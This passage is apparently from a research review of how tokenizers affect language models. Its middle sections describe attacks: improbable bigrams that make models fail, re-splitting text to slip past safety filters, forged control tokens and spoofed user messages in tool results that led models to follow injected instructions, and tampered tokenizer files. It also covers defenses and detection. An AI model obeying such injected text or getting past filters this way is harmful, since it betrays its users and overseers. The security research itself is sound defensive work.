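The tokenizer causes much of the difference in price and usable context between languages. The amount of training text probably matters more for accuracy, because a model learns both a language and its facts from that text. Sharing one vocabulary across languages probably also reduces accuracy in the most finely split languages, but nobody has measured by how much. A good test would train several models on the same multilingual text, vary only how many vocabulary entries go to one language, and ask each model the same factual questions in that language. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4o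 in Hindi wouldn't isolate the tokenizer's effect, because OpenAI changed far more than the tokenizer between them.

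## Strings chosen to make a model or a filter fail

Some tokens in byte-level vocabularies start or end partway through a character. In ordinary text this rarely matters, because the neighboring tokens supply the missing bytes. But someone who wants a model to fail can combine two such tokens that would almost never appear side by side in real text.

### Improbable bigrams

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, call tokens with leftover bytes incomplete tokens, and the strange pairs improbable bigrams. One example is the Hindi letter ट followed by the Chinese character 能 ("ability"). Each takes three bytes, but Qwen2.5's tokenizer doesn't split the text between them:

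| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes | E0 A4 | 9F E8 83 BD |
| Contents | the first two bytes of ट | the last byte of ट, then all of 能 |

The bytes E0 A4 begin 64 different characters in the Hindi script, so the model needs the next token, normally from Hindi or a related language, to identify the character. Here the second token supplies the Hindi letter's last byte, 9F, but it normally follows part of a Chinese character, as in 功能 ("function"), whose first character also ends in 9F. When asked what the pair meant, Qwen2.5 failed to identify the Hindi letter and described a symbol with no standard meaning. When the researchers split the same text between the two characters, the model identified the letter correctly.

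Jang and colleagues suspect that an incomplete token depends so heavily on familiar neighbors that a model misreads it next to an unfamiliar one. To test this, they constructed up to 100 mixed-script pairs for each of five models. They counted a pair as a failure only if the model could not repeat it in any of four prompts. They used Land and Bartolo's measures to exclude the less well-trained half of each vocabulary, so that glitch tokens would not explain the results. For comparison, they also built pairs of complete tokens with similar levels of training.

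| Model | Failures on improbable bigrams | Failures on pairs of complete tokens | Failures on improbable bigrams split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
| Exaone 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command-R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column is the best evidence because it uses the same text as the first. The re-split text takes more tokens, in a sequence the tokenizer would never produce, yet four of the five models did better with it. Failures almost disappeared in Llama and Mistral, so the incomplete tokens must have caused most of those models' failures. Exaone still failed on half the pairs, which suggests it also has trouble with the odd text itself.

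Command-R did slightly worse on the re-split text. Since 81 of its 100 pairs combined Hebrew and Korean, Jang and colleagues tested 38 such pairs on Llama. Re-splitting reduced Llama's failures from 32 to 20, so Jang and colleagues conclude that the languages don't explain Command-R's result. But Llama still failed on 53 percent of these pairs after re-splitting, about ten times its failure rate on its other re-split pairs. The combination of languages may therefore explain part of the result, although Llama's Hebrew tokens are also less well trained.

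These tests measured repetition, not factual accuracy, but copying errors can still do harm. For example, an attacker could choose a username that an AI moderator can't write. Developers can prevent the problem before training by removing incomplete tokens or by stopping BPE from merging across character boundaries. Tokenizers that use byte fallback in the narrower sense already avoid tokens that mix parts of two characters.

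### When a filter and a model split text differently

Many services check text with a safety filter, often a smaller model with its own tokenizer, so the filter and the main model may split the same text into very different tokens. The toy vocabulary from the first section splits "winslow" into five tokens, while a larger vocabulary might have one token for the whole name. If the filter used the toy vocabulary and the main model used the larger one, the filter could miss a name that the main model recognizes.

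Filters with BPE or WordPiece tokenizers have been more vulnerable to this problem than filters with Unigram tokenizers. WordPiece, which BERT uses, repeatedly takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the remaining text. Unigram compares ways of splitting the whole word and selects the most probable, so it is probably more likely to keep a familiar word intact after a small change. A filter's model family usually determines its tokenizer, so its vulnerability is fairly easy to predict.

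*SelfGrader* (2026) reports that changing how words split into tokens weakened some filters that write out a verdict, but not a filter that reads its verdict from token scores.

A filter and a model can process different tokens for the same text even if they share a tokenizer. If users can send raw tokens, the model may process a non-canonical sequence while the filter tokenizes the text canonically. Checking the exact tokens the model receives would remove this difference, but the filter would also have to work on unusual tokenizations.

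### Text or raw tokens

An attacker's options depend on whether users can send raw tokens or only text, whether the service neutralizes control tokens in that text, and whether its tokenizer file is authentic.

Hosted chat services usually accept only text, so users can't submit the artificial tokenizations that Baser and colleagues used to recover edited facts. They also can't submit requests re-split into different tokens, which can weaken a model's refusals, according to work cited by Ghosh and Jyothi. They can still submit improbable bigrams, because Jang and colleagues used only token pairs that the tokenizer produces from text.

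Many automated attacks search for harmful sequences of tokens instead of text, and some of the sequences they find can't be produced by tokenizing any text. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolbox for testing models, explains that earlier programs often checked for this only in the attacker's part of the prompt. A sequence that passes this check can still be impossible in a real conversation, because the tokenizer may merge its first or last characters with the text around it. The toolbox therefore checks the whole conversation. Studies that don't may overstate the risk to hosted services, but not to open models, whose users control the tokens.

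### Control tokens in user text

A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence, in which reserved tokens called control tokens mark where each message begins and ends. Each control token has a written name, which developers publish with open models. If that name appears in a user's message or on a web page, the tokenizer may convert it into the real control token. Text from the web page could then look like a new message from the user. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads.

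Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, checked 256 tokenizers from widely downloaded open chat models and found that, by default, all of them converted the names of control tokens into the tokens themselves. The usual remedy is an option in Hugging Face's tokenizer software that treats the names as ordinary text, but 56.6 percent of the tokenizers remained vulnerable with it on. The option covers only tokens that developers have labeled "special", and many developers don't label the markers for tool results and reasoning that way. With the option on, 85 percent of Qwen's tokenizers, 82 percent of Nvidia's and 72 percent of DeepSeek's were still vulnerable, but none of Meta's, Google's or OpenAI's were.

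In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a real control token. They put harmful instructions into a tool's output and counted how often the model called the attacker's tool. The forged markers have identical text in the first two columns below.

| Model | Real control tokens | Same text in ordinary tokens | Plain labels instead of markers |
|---|---|---|---|
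| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

Ordinary tokens also make the input longer, but adding the same number of tokens elsewhere changed the results by less than 2 percentage points. Most of the attack's success in the first three models therefore came from the control tokens themselves. Qwen seems to recognize the markers by reasoning about their text. With reasoning turned off, its rate with ordinary tokens fell to 35.8 percent.

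Deng and others had earlier found almost no effect in Qwen3-8B, but they measured a probability so close to 100 percent that even a large shift in the model's preference would barely change it. This explanation, from Zhan and colleagues, is convincing because they reproduced the earlier result with the same measure.

Yang and colleagues propose a stricter defense than Hugging Face's option. They remove the control tokens' names from the tokenizer that processes messages, and a separate program inserts the tokens' numbers between messages. A message then can't produce a control token, but the model still receives every character. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was 88.9 percent with the defense and 89.1 percent without it.

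Deleting the names from messages is also safe, but it damages legitimate text, such as a programmer's question about a chat format. Yang and colleagues asked models to copy, identify, count or redact these names. The models were 2.2 percent accurate when a filter had deleted the names, 8.5 percent with no defense and 59.9 percent with the new method.

Text that only looks like a control token can still fool a model. In Yang and colleagues' basic test, a forged user message succeeded 99.9 percent of the time with real control tokens and 92.8 percent with the new defense. The same instruction succeeded 62.4 percent of the time with no markers, so real control tokens had limited room to raise that rate. They mattered more when the developer's instructions told the model to treat the user's message as data. In that test, the defense lowered the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 98.3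 to 50.0 percent. In the basic test, however, the defense raised the success rate of forged developer instructions from 46.9 to 68.0 percent.

Attackers can also adapt when they can't use control tokens. Zhan and colleagues tried more than 100 other spellings of the markers on each model, and the best one brought the attack success rate on Llama back to 92.2 percent. In three of the four models, the best spelling used ordinary tokens whose embeddings resemble those of control tokens.

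Leading hosted models have the same weakness, even though they treat typed control-token names as ordinary text. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) put fake user messages into tool results. GPT-5.4 carried out 47.8 percent of the malicious tasks in these messages, almost as many as when the user asked directly (49.8 percent). For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 29.7 and 28.6 percent. The researchers allowed any text in the tool results, whereas a real product might filter some of it. Even so, the results show that neutralizing control tokens isn't enough, because models also use a message's style and layout to identify its author.

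As a further defense, Edelman and colleagues trained linear probes on a model's hidden states to detect who the model treats as the writer of each part of a conversation. A warning appears when the probes attribute part of a tool's output to the user. They separated normal from forged messages almost perfectly and added little computation, but using them requires access to the hidden states.

*Token Injection*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe presentation, reports that prompts containing control tokens could crash widely used model-serving software, including on major hosted platforms.

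### Whether the tokenizer file is authentic

A model's weights are useful only with the tokenizer they were trained with. An open model's tokenizer is usually a separate text file that is much easier to edit than the weights. Common software doesn't check that each string has its own number, according to NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*. If an altered file gave "deny" the number the model had learned for "allow", the model would receive the opposite of what the user wrote. An altered file could also make the user see a different word from the one the model generated.

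*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) showed that one altered entry in a tokenizer file can change the commands a model sends to other programs, without any change to the weights. Fine-tuning normally keeps the same vocabulary, so an altered file can spread to later versions of the model. The attacker must change the file on the user's system or persuade the user to download an altered copy, which is harder than sending a prompt, but one change affects every user of that copy.

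NVIDIA recommends checking the tokenizer file whenever the software loads it and logging token IDs as well as text, since a text log may look normal after tampering. Digital signatures can show whether a file has changed since it was published. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard that covers a model's weights, settings and tokenizer with one signature. NVIDIA signs its published models this way, and IBM lets users verify the signatures on its Granite models.

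A signature shows who published a tokenizer file but doesn't show whether the tokenizer is safe. This limitation matters when someone legitimately replaces a model's tokenizer, because the file is supposed to change. *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) warns that harmful changes can reuse spare vocabulary entries without changing the vocabulary's size, and recommends comparing the model's behavior before and after the swap.

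### Re-splitting and screening input

A service that accepts raw tokens can convert them to text and tokenize that text again. This restores the canonical tokenization and leaves ordinary input unchanged. It doesn't protect against improbable bigrams, because their canonical tokenization is the problem. It could also turn harmless text into real control tokens if the tokenizer converts control-token names, so the service would need a tokenizer that can't produce control tokens from messages.

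Splitting every input at random would disrupt attacks that rely on an exact token sequence, and it would break up some improbable bigrams. But it would also make ordinary answers worse. In Ghosh and Jyothi's tests, it lowered Llama's average score by almost a quarter. Random splitting could also bring back facts that developers had edited or deleted. Re-splitting only incomplete tokens that join characters from different scripts would be more promising. Jang and colleagues did this in their experiment but did not test it as a defense.

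A program can also re-split only suspicious words, but it will make mistakes. Zhu and colleagues built a misspelling detector that looked for rare, surprising or unusually fragmented words. They rejected two methods that re-split every flagged word because the false-repair rate was 22 to 25 percent.

Screening for unusually short tokens takes less compute. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses the average number of characters per token to detect text disguised with a cipher or another encoding. BPE has few long tokens for such text, so it splits the text into short pieces. One 613-character passage took 128 tokens in plain English and 294 after a simple cipher, so its average fell from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1. The paper's cutoff for GPT-4o's tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter would flag only the disguised version.

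This method classified 99.7 to 99.9 percent of about 120,000 prompts correctly, using the best cutoff for each of four tokenizers. The service has to tokenize the text anyway, so the check adds almost no computation. For prompts that are only partly disguised, Zychlinski and Kainan suggest applying the cutoff to a few tokens at a time.

These results are for English prompts, five-sixths of which were disguised. Real services receive mostly ordinary text, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent could matter, since a service would wrongly flag 5,000 of every million ordinary prompts. The method also worked much worse for Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text often has short tokens, so Zychlinski and Kainan add GPT-2's tokenizer to recognize such scripts. They did not test disguised text in those scripts. A service that simply blocked everything below the cutoff would reject many legitimate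 requests in them.

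## Training methods and architectures that reduce dependence on the tokenizer

Screening and re-splitting leave the model unchanged. Developers can also choose a better tokenizer, train a model on several tokenizations of the same text, or build a model that takes bytes as input. How much these changes could help depends on how strongly the tokenizer affects a model's behavior.

### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

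The strongest causal evidence comes from TokSuite, a set of 14 models that Altıntaş and colleagues trained the same way except for their tokenizers. Tokens shared between vocabularies started with the same random embeddings in each model. Vocabulary sizes range from 259, for Google's byte-level ByT5 tokenizer, to about 250,000.

The robustness test uses 40 easy questions, such as completing "The capital of France is", in English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi, plus small sets of arithmetic and science questions. Native speakers altered the questions in ways that change the tokens but not the meaning. For example, they typed Turkish as if on an English keyboard, left out accents, added misspellings and replaced Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones. The score is the relative drop in accuracy, so 0.25 means a model lost a quarter of its original accuracy. The table shows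 six of the 14 tokenizers.

| Tokenizer | Average drop | English spelling and grammar errors | Typos and scanning errors in other languages | Styled characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| XGLM | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Tekken | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

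Twelve of the 14 averages are between 0.22 and 0.26, so the choice among most of the tokenizers hardly mattered. Styled characters, such as letters in circles, hurt every model badly except the one with XGLM's tokenizer. That tokenizer converts them to plain letters first, but this means the model can't reproduce the styled text.

TokenMonster had the lowest average drop in accuracy, despite having a small vocabulary built only from English. It limits the number of token sequences that can represent one word, for instance by treating "hello" the same with or without a leading space. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that this consistency explains the result. But the TokenMonster model was also less accurate on the original questions, so its accuracy had less room to fall before reaching chance.

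Altıntaş and colleagues describe ByT5 as substantially more robust than standard tokenizers. It did best on English spelling and grammar errors, but its average drop of 0.22 is no better than those of two ordinary BPE tokenizers in the set. They also conclude that the tokenizer matters more than the model's size, but their evidence for this is weak. Their models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, all trained with the Llama tokenizer, had average drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. The largest model's improvement of 0.04 is as big as the full range of average drops among 12 of the 14 tokenizers.

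The tokenizer also affected accuracy on ordinary text. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) ran the same 14 models on a wider set of benchmarks. The best and worst models differed by 4.5 percentage points on average across the five languages, and on one benchmark the scores ranged from 36 to 82 percent. Some of this gap may come from model size, since a larger vocabulary needs a larger embedding table and the models ranged from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters.

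### Why better compression doesn't mean better answers

Few developers can afford to train 14 models to choose a tokenizer, so they usually judge a vocabulary by compression, meaning how few tokens it needs for a sample of text. In June 2026, Pickled ML described a method that treats every string in the sample as a candidate and searches for the set of a given size that needs the fewest tokens. In some settings, it found the best possible vocabulary. The best existing methods were often within 1 percent of this optimum, so there is little compression left to gain.

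That result applies only to the text used to build the vocabulary, after a rule has split it into words. A vocabulary optimal for that sample may do worse on new text. Pickled ML also points out that a slightly larger vocabulary makes up for slight inefficiency.

Compression reduces the computation needed to run a model but doesn't predict its accuracy well. Lopardo and colleagues compared 29 measures of tokenizer quality, including compression, with the performance of 159 models in nine languages. Nineteen correlated significantly with performance, but the strongest correlation was only 0.27. After the researchers accounted for model size, no measure explained more than an additional 1.5 percent of the variation. Nearly every measure correlated positively with scores on some tasks and negatively with scores on others. The models had at most a few billion parameters, and many of the smaller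 ones scored close to chance on some tests, so a stronger relationship could exist in larger models.

Compression probably predicts so little because token counts don't measure what the tokens stand for. A vocabulary with perfect compression could still use one token for both the country and the surname "Jordan", encode "strawberry" in tokens that don't show its letters, and split "Praskalo" into unrelated pieces.

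### Training on several tokenizations

Developers can train a model to handle many ways of splitting the same text. An early method, BPE-dropout (2020), randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges, so the same word is split in different ways. Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) write in *STOCHASTOK* that BPE-dropout is slow and can produce tokens that an existing model has no embeddings for.

Their own method, StochasTok, starts from the canonical tokenization. It picks a token at random and, if possible, replaces it with two tokens from the vocabulary that spell the same string. It repeats this a set number of times, usually a tenth of the number of tokens in the text, so a text of 1,000 tokens grows to at most 1,100. With the toy vocabulary from the first section, "lowest" starts as [low, est]. If the method picks "est", the only possible replacement is [es, t], which gives [low, es, t].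 If it then picks "low", the result is [lo, w, es, t]. If it instead picks "t", nothing changes.

Sims and colleagues pretrained English models with 50 million parameters using StochasTok, BPE-dropout, or standard tokenization. They then fine-tuned all the models with standard tokenization on word games, such as choosing the word with the most n's. The StochasTok model quickly reached almost perfect accuracy, the standard model never reached high accuracy, and the BPE-dropout model was in between. StochasTok did not lower scores on standard language tests. It also helped a small model learn addition, and the model stayed accurate when the researchers split the numbers in ways it had not seen.

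An existing model doesn't have to be retrained from scratch to benefit from StochasTok. After 30,000 steps of ordinary training, the 50-million-parameter model learned the word games with another 2,000 steps of StochasTok training.

Larger models may not need this help with spelling. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the same games using only standard tokens, and it scored 94 percent. But the model had learned to depend on those tokens, and its accuracy fell by 29.8 points when the researchers split the questions into tokens at random. After fine-tuning with a small amount of StochasTok, the drop was 11.7 points, and with five times as many splits it was 0.5 points.

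StochasTok can't produce every tokenization, because it splits tokens only in two. It can't turn "revolution" into [re, vol, ution] if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary. Steger and colleagues therefore developed a method that samples uniformly from all tokenizations with a given number of extra splits. It helped most with adversarial tokenizations, which an attacker selects to make the model fail. Accuracy on these was 6.1 percent after standard fine-tuning and 69.6 percent after training with the new method, so an attacker would still succeed on many questions. The models were fine-tuned and tested on the same kind of word game, so the results may not carry over to factual questions or refusals.

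A weaker version needs no training. Steger and colleagues put ten solved examples, split into tokens at random, before each question. When the examples had standard tokens, randomly splitting the question lowered a larger Llama model's accuracy on easy science questions from 78.1 to 71.3 percent. With randomly split examples, accuracy fell only from 77.6 to 75.2 percent. But randomly split examples lowered accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 68.3 to 62.3 percent when the question had its standard tokens.

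Ghosh and Jyothi tested whether this kind of training helps in languages it doesn't include. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 1,116 English science questions and tested it in all 27 languages in their study. Both fine-tuned models in the table trained on 30 copies of each question.

| Training | Standard tokens | Random tokens | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 identical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
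| 30 copies, mostly split differently | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

Ghosh and Jyothi conclude that varied training makes models more robust across languages. Accuracy on random tokens rose by 3 points, but identical copies account for 1.9 of those points. The relative drop in accuracy was no smaller than before training, so the model got better at science questions but did not become less dependent on its usual tokens. Steger and colleagues may have found a much larger effect because they used about 10,000 training questions and tested the model on the same task in the same language.

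Training on varied tokenizations might also help with two problems from earlier sections. Sims and colleagues found that it brings a model's internal states for different tokenizations of a word closer together. An edit made under one tokenization might then work under others, making a deleted fact harder to recover. Random splitting would also give the model some exposure to leftover tokens such as "rastructure", which otherwise almost never appear. None of these studies tested either idea. Varied tokenization wouldn't help with " SolidGoldMagikarp", because that string is missing from the training text and can't appear under any tokenization.

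### Changing the vocabulary

Developers can also remove leftover tokens from the vocabulary. The toy tokenizer needs "es" and "lo" only as steps toward "est" and "low". It could keep those merges but split "es" or "lo" back into letters whenever either is left over at the end. The model would then need no embeddings for them. Doing this before training takes almost no extra work and would free space for more useful tokens. It wouldn't prevent glitch tokens caused by a mismatch between the tokenizer's sample and the training text. To prevent those, developers have to build the vocabulary from the model's training text.

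Removing tokens after training is riskier. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that pruning or replacing a vocabulary changes how familiar text splits into tokens, so the model receives sequences that were rare in its training data. This fix can therefore create the same kind of unfamiliar input that lowered accuracy in their tests.

SuperBPE, a 2025 method, lets tokens cross spaces, so "New York" can be a single token. Text then takes fewer tokens, which makes a model faster. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave an existing billion-parameter model SuperBPE vocabularies of 200,000 and 400,000 entries. The model kept most of its accuracy, but the speed advantage disappeared somewhere between those two sizes, because the model must compute a score for every vocabulary entry each time it generates a token. Longer tokens also hide more letters from the model, and many names would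 still be too rare to get their own token.

Vocabulary added to a trained model needs new embeddings. Developers can estimate them from the old ones or train them. They can also use distillation, which trains the converted model to reproduce the original model's predictions. The most thorough replacement removes word pieces from both the input and the output.

### How byte-level models group bytes

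A model that reads bytes doesn't need a vocabulary of word pieces, but it has to process at least four times as many units as a model that reads tokens. Newer byte-level models reduce the computation by grouping bytes into patches. A small network reads the bytes, a large transformer processes one state per patch, and another small network turns the results back into bytes. Longer patches make the model faster because the large transformer, which accounts for most of the computation, has fewer states to process.

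Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) places patch boundaries using entropy, the measure of uncertainty that GlitchMiner also uses. A small separate model predicts each byte, and a new patch begins where the prediction is uncertain. For example, the letter after "Helsin" is easy to guess, so "k" would probably stay in the same patch. The first letter of the word after "Helsinki" is much harder to predict and would probably start a new one.

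H-Net learns its boundaries together with the rest of the model. It compares the states of two neighboring bytes:

boundary score = ½ × (1 − cosine similarity)

If the similarity between two adjacent bytes is 0.9, the score is 0.05 and the bytes stay together. If the similarity is −0.4, the score is 0.7, and with a cutoff of 0.5, H-Net starts a new patch. H-Net can also repeat the process on the patches. In an example from *From Tokens to Bytes I*, by Cartesia, a company that develops H-Nets, the first stage divides "The end of tokens" into its four words and the second joins the first three.

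Cartesia reports that a newer H-Net matches an open transformer with 3 billion parameters while using a tenth of the computing power and training data. This is promising, but the two models come from different developers, so the gain may be partly or entirely due to better data or training rather than to reading bytes.

### Converting an existing model to bytes

Training a competitive byte-level model from scratch means repeating all the work that goes into a leading model. Minixhofer and colleagues avoid this with byteification, which converts a trained model into a byte-level one. Their main example, Bolmo, is converted from the open model Olmo 3 7B. It keeps Olmo's transformer layers and replaces the parts that read and write tokens.

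In the first stage, the transformer layers stay fixed while the new parts train. The new parts learn to place patch boundaries where the old tokenizer placed token boundaries, to give the transformer nearly the same input as the original tokens did, and to assign each patch the probability that Olmo gave the corresponding token. This stage uses the equivalent of 9.8 billion tokens of text. In the second stage, the whole model trains on another 39.3 billion, which is less than 1 percent of a typical pretraining run.

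Earlier byte-level models had trouble imitating a tokenizer because they placed boundaries using only the text so far, while a tokenizer also uses the text that follows. For example, it may end a token after "Wor" in "Wor!" but not in "World!". Bolmo therefore looks one byte ahead when processing input, which is enough to reproduce more than 99 percent of the tokenizer's boundary decisions. It can't look ahead when generating text, so it predicts each byte together with whether a patch (a group of bytes) ends there.

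LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced the publication of this work in *Nature* in October. The results below are from the preprint, which lists them by task.

| Task | Olmo 3 7B | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and editing letters in English (CUTE) | 56.9 | 78.6 |
| Similar tasks in other languages | 55.1 | 71.6 |
| Writing a working program on the first try (HumanEval) | 49.0 | 40.6 |
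| Writing a working program within 16 tries (HumanEval) | 71.1 | 74.7 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 73.1 | 68.0 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 37.5 | 29.8 |
| Jeopardy questions | 60.3 | 56.8 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 32.6 | 28.6 |

Bolmo is much better at spelling and somewhat worse at mathematics, factual questions and first attempts at code. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the losses to the additional training, which can weaken a finished model even if it keeps its tokenizer. According to 何 (2026), in *AI聊天機器人學會「逐位元」閱讀 精細理解文字能力大躍進*, the *Nature* version also covers conversions of Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. It reports similar gains on letters, with scores of 78.1 for Bolmo and 54.3 for Olmo 3, but includes only models of up to about 8 billion parameters.

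Bolmo's better spelling comes only partly from reading bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues also trained it on practice material similar to the CUTE tasks, equivalent to 75 million tokens. Olmo 3 still did worse than Bolmo after training on the same material, so access to letters does help. But three earlier byte-level models of similar size averaged between 47 and 50 on these tasks, below Olmo 3's 56, so a model that can read every letter can still spell poorly without enough training or practice.

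The factual results also depend more on training than on the choice between bytes and tokens. On the Jeopardy questions, the byte-level models in the comparison scored from 13.1 to 68.3 percent, and the best two beat Olmo 3. These models differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show whether reading bytes helps or harms recall.

Although Bolmo is a byte-level model, it still relies partly on Olmo's tokenizer. It learns that tokenizer's token boundaries, so an unfamiliar name probably still reaches the transformer in much the same pieces. It also keeps Olmo's table of token embeddings and adds to each byte the embedding of the longest Olmo token that ends at that byte. Minixhofer and colleagues say a larger byte-reading network could replace this table.

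At normal patch lengths, Bolmo generates text more slowly than Olmo 3. It becomes faster only when patches average about 6.6 bytes, compared with about 4.4 bytes per token in its training text. Longer patches gradually reduce accuracy. Developers can reuse fine-tuning done on Olmo 3. When Minixhofer and colleagues added the weight changes from an instruction-tuned Olmo 3 to Bolmo, its score for following instructions rose from 31.1 to 67.4 percent, slightly above the tuned Olmo's 66.9. They did not report whether refusals of harmful requests also transfer.

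### What each remedy fixes and who uses it

Some entries in this table are inferences from how the methods work, because most of the studies did not test for every failure.

| Remedy | Should reduce | Leaves largely unchanged | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on varied tokenizations | Errors on unusual splits | Higher token counts in some languages | Slightly longer training text |
| Removing leftover tokens | Glitch tokens left over from merging | Poor spelling | Very little before training, unfamiliar splits afterward |
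| Tokens that cross spaces | Number of tokens and running costs | Poor spelling and rare names | A larger vocabulary |
| Replacing the tokenizer | Token counts in neglected languages | Facts the model never learned | More training and some lost accuracy |
| Reading bytes | Poor spelling, glitch tokens and prompts that end inside a token | Uneven numbers of bytes per character | Slower writing or a new architecture |

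These methods don't add facts to the training text. A byte-level model receives every letter of "Raysko Praskalo" as input, but it can learn little about the waterfall if only a handful of documents mention it. Better handling of the name could help the model retrieve what it did learn, but this benefit is smaller and hard to measure.

Geometric-mean confidence scores rise when the same text is split into more pieces, and reading bytes would make this problem worse. If a model assigns "Helsinki" a total probability of 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.79 for three tokens but 0.92 for eight bytes. Developers would have to use the total probability or choose new cutoffs.

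No leading laboratory has publicly adopted a byte-level design for its main models. Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still relied on word pieces. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which released Bolmo, called earlier byte-level approaches "a research curiosity". In October 2026, LMU Munich still described byte-level approaches as not yet a viable alternative in practice. Some companies may already use varied tokenizations in training, but they disclose too little to tell, and the published vocabulary would not show it.

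*Meta新研究：字节模型蒸馏后，天花板破了* (henry, 2026) describes work by Meta and the University of Washington that trains small byte-level models to imitate Llama 3 8B. A byte has only 256 possible values, while Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 entries, so the researchers can store the teacher's full set of probabilities instead of just the highest ones. Extrapolating from smaller training runs, they predict that, with enough training, the byte-level students will be 4 points more accurate on average than students that learn from tokens.
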